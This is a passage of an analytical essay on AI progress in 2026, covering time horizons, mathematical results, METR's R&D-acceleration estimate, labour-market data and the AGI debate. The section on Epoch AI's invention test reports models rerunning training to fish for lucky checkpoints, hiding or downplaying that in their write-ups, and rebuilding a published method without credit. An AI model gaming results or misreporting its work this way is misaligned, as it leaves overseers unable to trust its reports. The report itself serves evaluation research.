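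The time horizons are based on how long tasks take humans, and those times are also uncertain. In the forum post *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that allowing for this uncertainty changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. But a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons too long or too short by a factor of 2.3. The horizons are therefore better evidence of how fast AI is improving than of how long a task it can do today.

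### The mathematics results

The mathematics results of 2026 look most like a jump. In September, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem by running about 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours, according to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI #196*.

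Both are among the seven Millennium Prize problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven before September 2026. At that rate of one in 26 years, solving two in three months amounts to about 50 years of progress. That would count as a jump by AI Impacts' lower standard, but not a robust one, because a single earlier solution is not enough to establish a trend.

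A count of solved problems also leaves out any progress made before a problem is solved. A system that gets 90 percent of the way to a proof scores the same as one that gets nowhere, so steady improvement can produce a sudden result, as it did with the first transatlantic flight.

The amount of work mattered too. Ten thousand agents running for 88 hours is 880,000 agent-hours, the hours one person would work in 440 years. Some of what looks like a leap in ability may therefore come from a company's willingness to use so much computing power on one problem. This makes little difference to a mathematician who had planned a career around that problem, but it matters for forecasting, because the computing power used on a problem can rise much faster than ability.

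Work on known proofs has also sped up. In September, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents had written in 11 days. Two months later, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported that the new models had done the same job in 30 hours, almost nine times as fast. The second attempt may have had advantages besides a better model, such as more agents or lessons from the first.

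### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

A fast takeoff requires a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a news summary, reports that METR's staff worked at the company for more than 11 weeks, interviewed about 15 people and examined internal data. They used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to compare progress since October 2025 with progress in the 19 months before.

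| Comparison | Pace since October 2025, relative to before |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main estimate | 1.9 times (95% range 1.5–2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analyzing the data | 1.1–2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

The lower figure for all developers could mean that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration. It could also mean that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other companies do.

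METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. If AI accounts for that share of a doubling, it multiplies the pace by 2^0.8, or about 1.7. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this puts AI's contribution five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They all now expect that AI will probably become able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows it down.

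Outsiders can't fully check METR's conclusions. Anthropic let METR publish its main findings about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR also notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

The published scores could reflect either a one-time jump or a lasting increase in the pace of progress. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) concedes that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump, when Anthropic built its larger Mythos model, with no faster progress otherwise, but thinks the scores of unreleased models rule this out. In a forum comment, *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Mythos fits well if progress afterwards is also 1.63 times as fast. The distinction matters because a larger model gives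 a one-time gain, while a feedback loop would keep speeding up progress.

Anthropic's other figures suggest that AI helps a great deal with coding. Its staff merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone made each researcher more than twice as productive, assuming the code is as good and concise as before. Others at METR disagree.

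#### Epoch AI's test of invention

AI is much worse at coming up with research ideas. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) tested whether a model could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips and no internet access, and neither had seen the paper describing the human method. The models had to come up with ideas, program them, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

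GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain by a generous estimate, but it made training much slower. After correcting for the slowdown and excluding improvements that did not count, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 percent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method did not help.

Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made their results look better than they were. They repeated almost identical training runs so that one would eventually score well by chance. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. A company using such systems would have to pay people to check everything, which would reduce the speedup.

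Newer models did not match the human paper, even though it was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra came closest by partly rebuilding the published method, without acknowledging it. Claude Fable 5.1 tried the method, got poor results and abandoned it. So part of the difficulty is making an idea work, in addition to coming up with it.

Owen and Bye tested only one invention, and they chose one that had succeeded. Most human researchers given the same chips and no hints might also fail to match it. The result is good evidence that AI could not reliably replace AI researchers in mid-2026, but weaker evidence about how far it was from doing so. Owen and Bye note that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have.

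The test is also compatible with METR's estimate, because research can go faster even if AI rarely invents anything. People can choose the ideas while AI writes the code and runs the experiments. An intelligence explosion requires more than this kind of speedup. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, sees strong evidence that AI will fully automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would keep accelerating afterwards. A twofold speedup without a shortage of computing power contradicts economists who expected a severe bottleneck from the start, but the bottleneck could still appear at five or ten times the speed.

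### Test scores and ordinary work

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff needed done. None met the organization's standard for an employee, not even the two with the highest scores on its Epoch Capabilities Index.

METR has found similar limits. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated the group's tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The new version includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful, and the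 models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In earlier work, METR found that AI did much worse when a person judged the whole result than when an automatic test graded it.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between benchmarks and real work with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times as long as those at Google. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so with METR's doubling time of 131 days, performance on real work at OpenAI would be about 22 months behind the benchmarks.

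If both horizons kept doubling at the same rate, the gap between them would delay AI's effect on jobs by only about two years. Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicted. Four months of data is too little to settle this, and Naam's benchmark figures are estimates converted from another index. But the gap helps explain how AI can solve famous mathematical problems while most offices still employ the same people.

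### Growth and jobs

By one rough comparison, AI has spread faster than electricity did. Three years after ChatGPT's release, workers were using generative AI to help with 5.7 percent of work tasks, while electric motors still accounted for a smaller share of factory power after almost 20 years. However, the two figures measure different things, and an office worker can start using a chatbot without rebuilding anything.

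Most of AI's visible effect on GDP so far comes from building data centers rather than from using AI. The economist Jason Furman (2026) estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* that this construction has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. The effect is small for such a large investment boom because most of the money is spent on imports, which don't count toward GDP. Adding the effect of the stock market boom brings the total to about 0.6 percent, or just over three months of growth at last year's rate of 2.2 percent.

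Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". Productivity is a better measure than investment of whether AI is transforming the economy, since companies can spend heavily on data centers that nobody ends up needing.

The evidence on jobs is mixed, and most of it concerns young people. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) found that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than among their peers. This figure is relative, so it does not mean that 19 percent of the jobs disappeared. The gap would be 19 percent if, for example, employment fell from 100 to 90 in exposed jobs and rose from 100 to 111 elsewhere.

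Banque de France's *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (2026) reports that permanent hiring of young people in France has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, with no discernible fall in the total number of workers. This could happen if employers fill fewer vacancies but keep their existing staff. The fall in hiring would then be an early sign of a change that takes years to affect total employment.

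Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs that AI hardly affects, so something else must be hurting young workers there, and it may explain part of the American and French results too. Interest rates were rising sharply in late 2022, just as ChatGPT appeared. A resulting slump could explain why jobs more exposed to AI did worse only if those jobs, such as programming, were also more sensitive to interest rates.

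Even if AI caused the whole American gap, it would barely change national figures. If 8 percent of workers are aged 22 to 25, and a fifth of them have highly exposed jobs, losing 19 percent of those jobs would affect about 0.3 percent of all workers. That could be a serious problem for a recent graduate, but it is far below Amodei's 10 to 20 percent unemployment.

### Fields that changed within months

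In late 2026 several small fields changed abruptly. By mid-November, security researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities since January, over twice the total for 2025. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4 percent, which implies that the number exploited also more than doubled, from fewer than 700 to about 1,400.

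People with no special training in codes have been using AI to solve historical ciphers. AFP's *"Mixed feelings"* (2026) describes how an engineer, Carter Church, took six hours with GPT-6 Astra to decipher an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said in October that AI had helped people solve most of the list since mid-September.

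Teams of volunteers used to spend years reconstructing the source code of a single old video game, the human-readable instructions that companies rarely publish. In October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work, as 404 Media reports in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down...* (2026). An activity can lose its social purpose even as it becomes much more productive.

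People in these fields can quickly check whether a result is right. A correctly deciphered letter makes sense, and TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) points out that a computer can compare a rebuilt game with the original. A researcher can usually demonstrate a security flaw by triggering it. AI can therefore make thousands of attempts and keep only the successful ones. The work is also entirely digital, and one person can do it without a license, a budget or a manager's approval.

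Progress is slower when other people have to act on the results. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) covers a critical review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the people responsible for the software. Some organizations have kept up better. Microsoft fixed over 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any earlier full year, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026).

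Scientific papers have no quick test of quality, and AI has mostly increased their number. Monthly submissions to the preprint server arXiv roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. In its announcement *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv complained of "thin papers of narrow scope" and limited each person to two submissions a month. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 the next month. Doubling in two years means growth of about 41 percent a year, which is fast but much less abrupt than what happened to ciphers.

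These fields are a biased sample because they attracted attention by changing fast. Automatic checking is not enough to cause sudden change. Programmers have long been able to test code automatically, but most companies still employ them, partly because someone has to decide what the program should do. The examples support the more limited prediction that sudden change is most likely where a machine can check the result and few people need to approve it.

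Cryptography may show how a sudden change in one field affects many others. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, reports that in early December US security agencies and eight large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can withstand quantum computers, after recent advances in breaking codes. Such an advance can happen overnight, but banks, hospitals and government offices take much longer to replace their encryption, and slow adoption increases the danger until they finish.

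### The claim that AGI already exists

In February 2026 Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued in *Nature* that AGI had already arrived. Their comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, points out that we call people generally intelligent without expecting them to be perfect or to master every subject. By that standard, they argue, a system that can converse, write programs and solve hard problems in many fields is generally intelligent too.

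If the article is right that AGI has already arrived, Altman's prediction that it would go "whooshing by" came true. No government declared an emergency, and most people probably never heard of the article. Unemployment was still low in August, and overall public concern about AI had hardly changed since 2023.

Other experts did not consider the matter settled. About eleven weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel using a much stricter definition of AGI. The median expert did not expect AGI until 2050, even assuming that it arrives this century. In November, the business professor Ethan Mollick still called Claude Fable 5.2 only "almost" AGI, or "jagged" AGI (Mowshowitz 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). A "jagged" system is superb at some tasks and weak at others that seem no harder.

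The disagreement is mostly about how to define AGI, and the definition largely determines how quiet its arrival will be. A system could pass a test of broad competence even if few employers would trust it to work alone, so passing need not change much. The institute's definition includes cost and reliability, so a system that met it would give employers an immediate reason to replace staff. The calm of 2026 therefore supports Altman's prediction if AGI is defined leniently, but it provides almost no evidence about what would happen under a strict definition.

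Most people may also be unable to notice when the best models improve. Mowshowitz thinks that for most everyday purposes Claude Fable 5.2 is not noticeably better than the cheaper Claude Opus 5.5. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and emails could miss a large advance in AI research.

### Why a calm economy is weak evidence about the future

Since *AI as Normal Technology* and *AI 2027* both expected ordinary employment figures for 2026, seeing them should barely change anyone's mind. Suppose someone gives a 30 percent chance that AI will eventually change the economy abruptly. If it will, there was perhaps a 90 percent chance that national statistics would still look ordinary at the end of 2026, and if it won't, a 95 percent chance. Having seen ordinary statistics, this person should now believe:

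0.3 × 0.9 / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.95) = 0.29

The lack of major disruption so far has lowered the estimate from 30 to 29 percent. It should have a larger effect on the estimate of someone who had expected mass unemployment by now.

Steady growth in the use of AI can also go unnoticed for years. Suppose that AI helps with 5.7 percent of tasks at the end of 2025, that this share doubles each year, and that AI saves a tenth of the time on each task it helps with.

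| End of year | Share of tasks done with AI's help | Growth in output that AI adds during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 11% | 0.6% |
| 2027 | 23% | 1.2% |
| 2028 | 46% | 2.4% |
| 2029 | 91% | 5.0% |

Economists could easily mistake the first year's 0.6 percent for an ordinary fluctuation, but the 5 percent three years later would be obvious. Nothing in this example changes suddenly, and AI doesn't get better at the tasks. If its use leveled off at 23 percent of tasks instead, there would be no boom, but the figures for 2026 would be the same.
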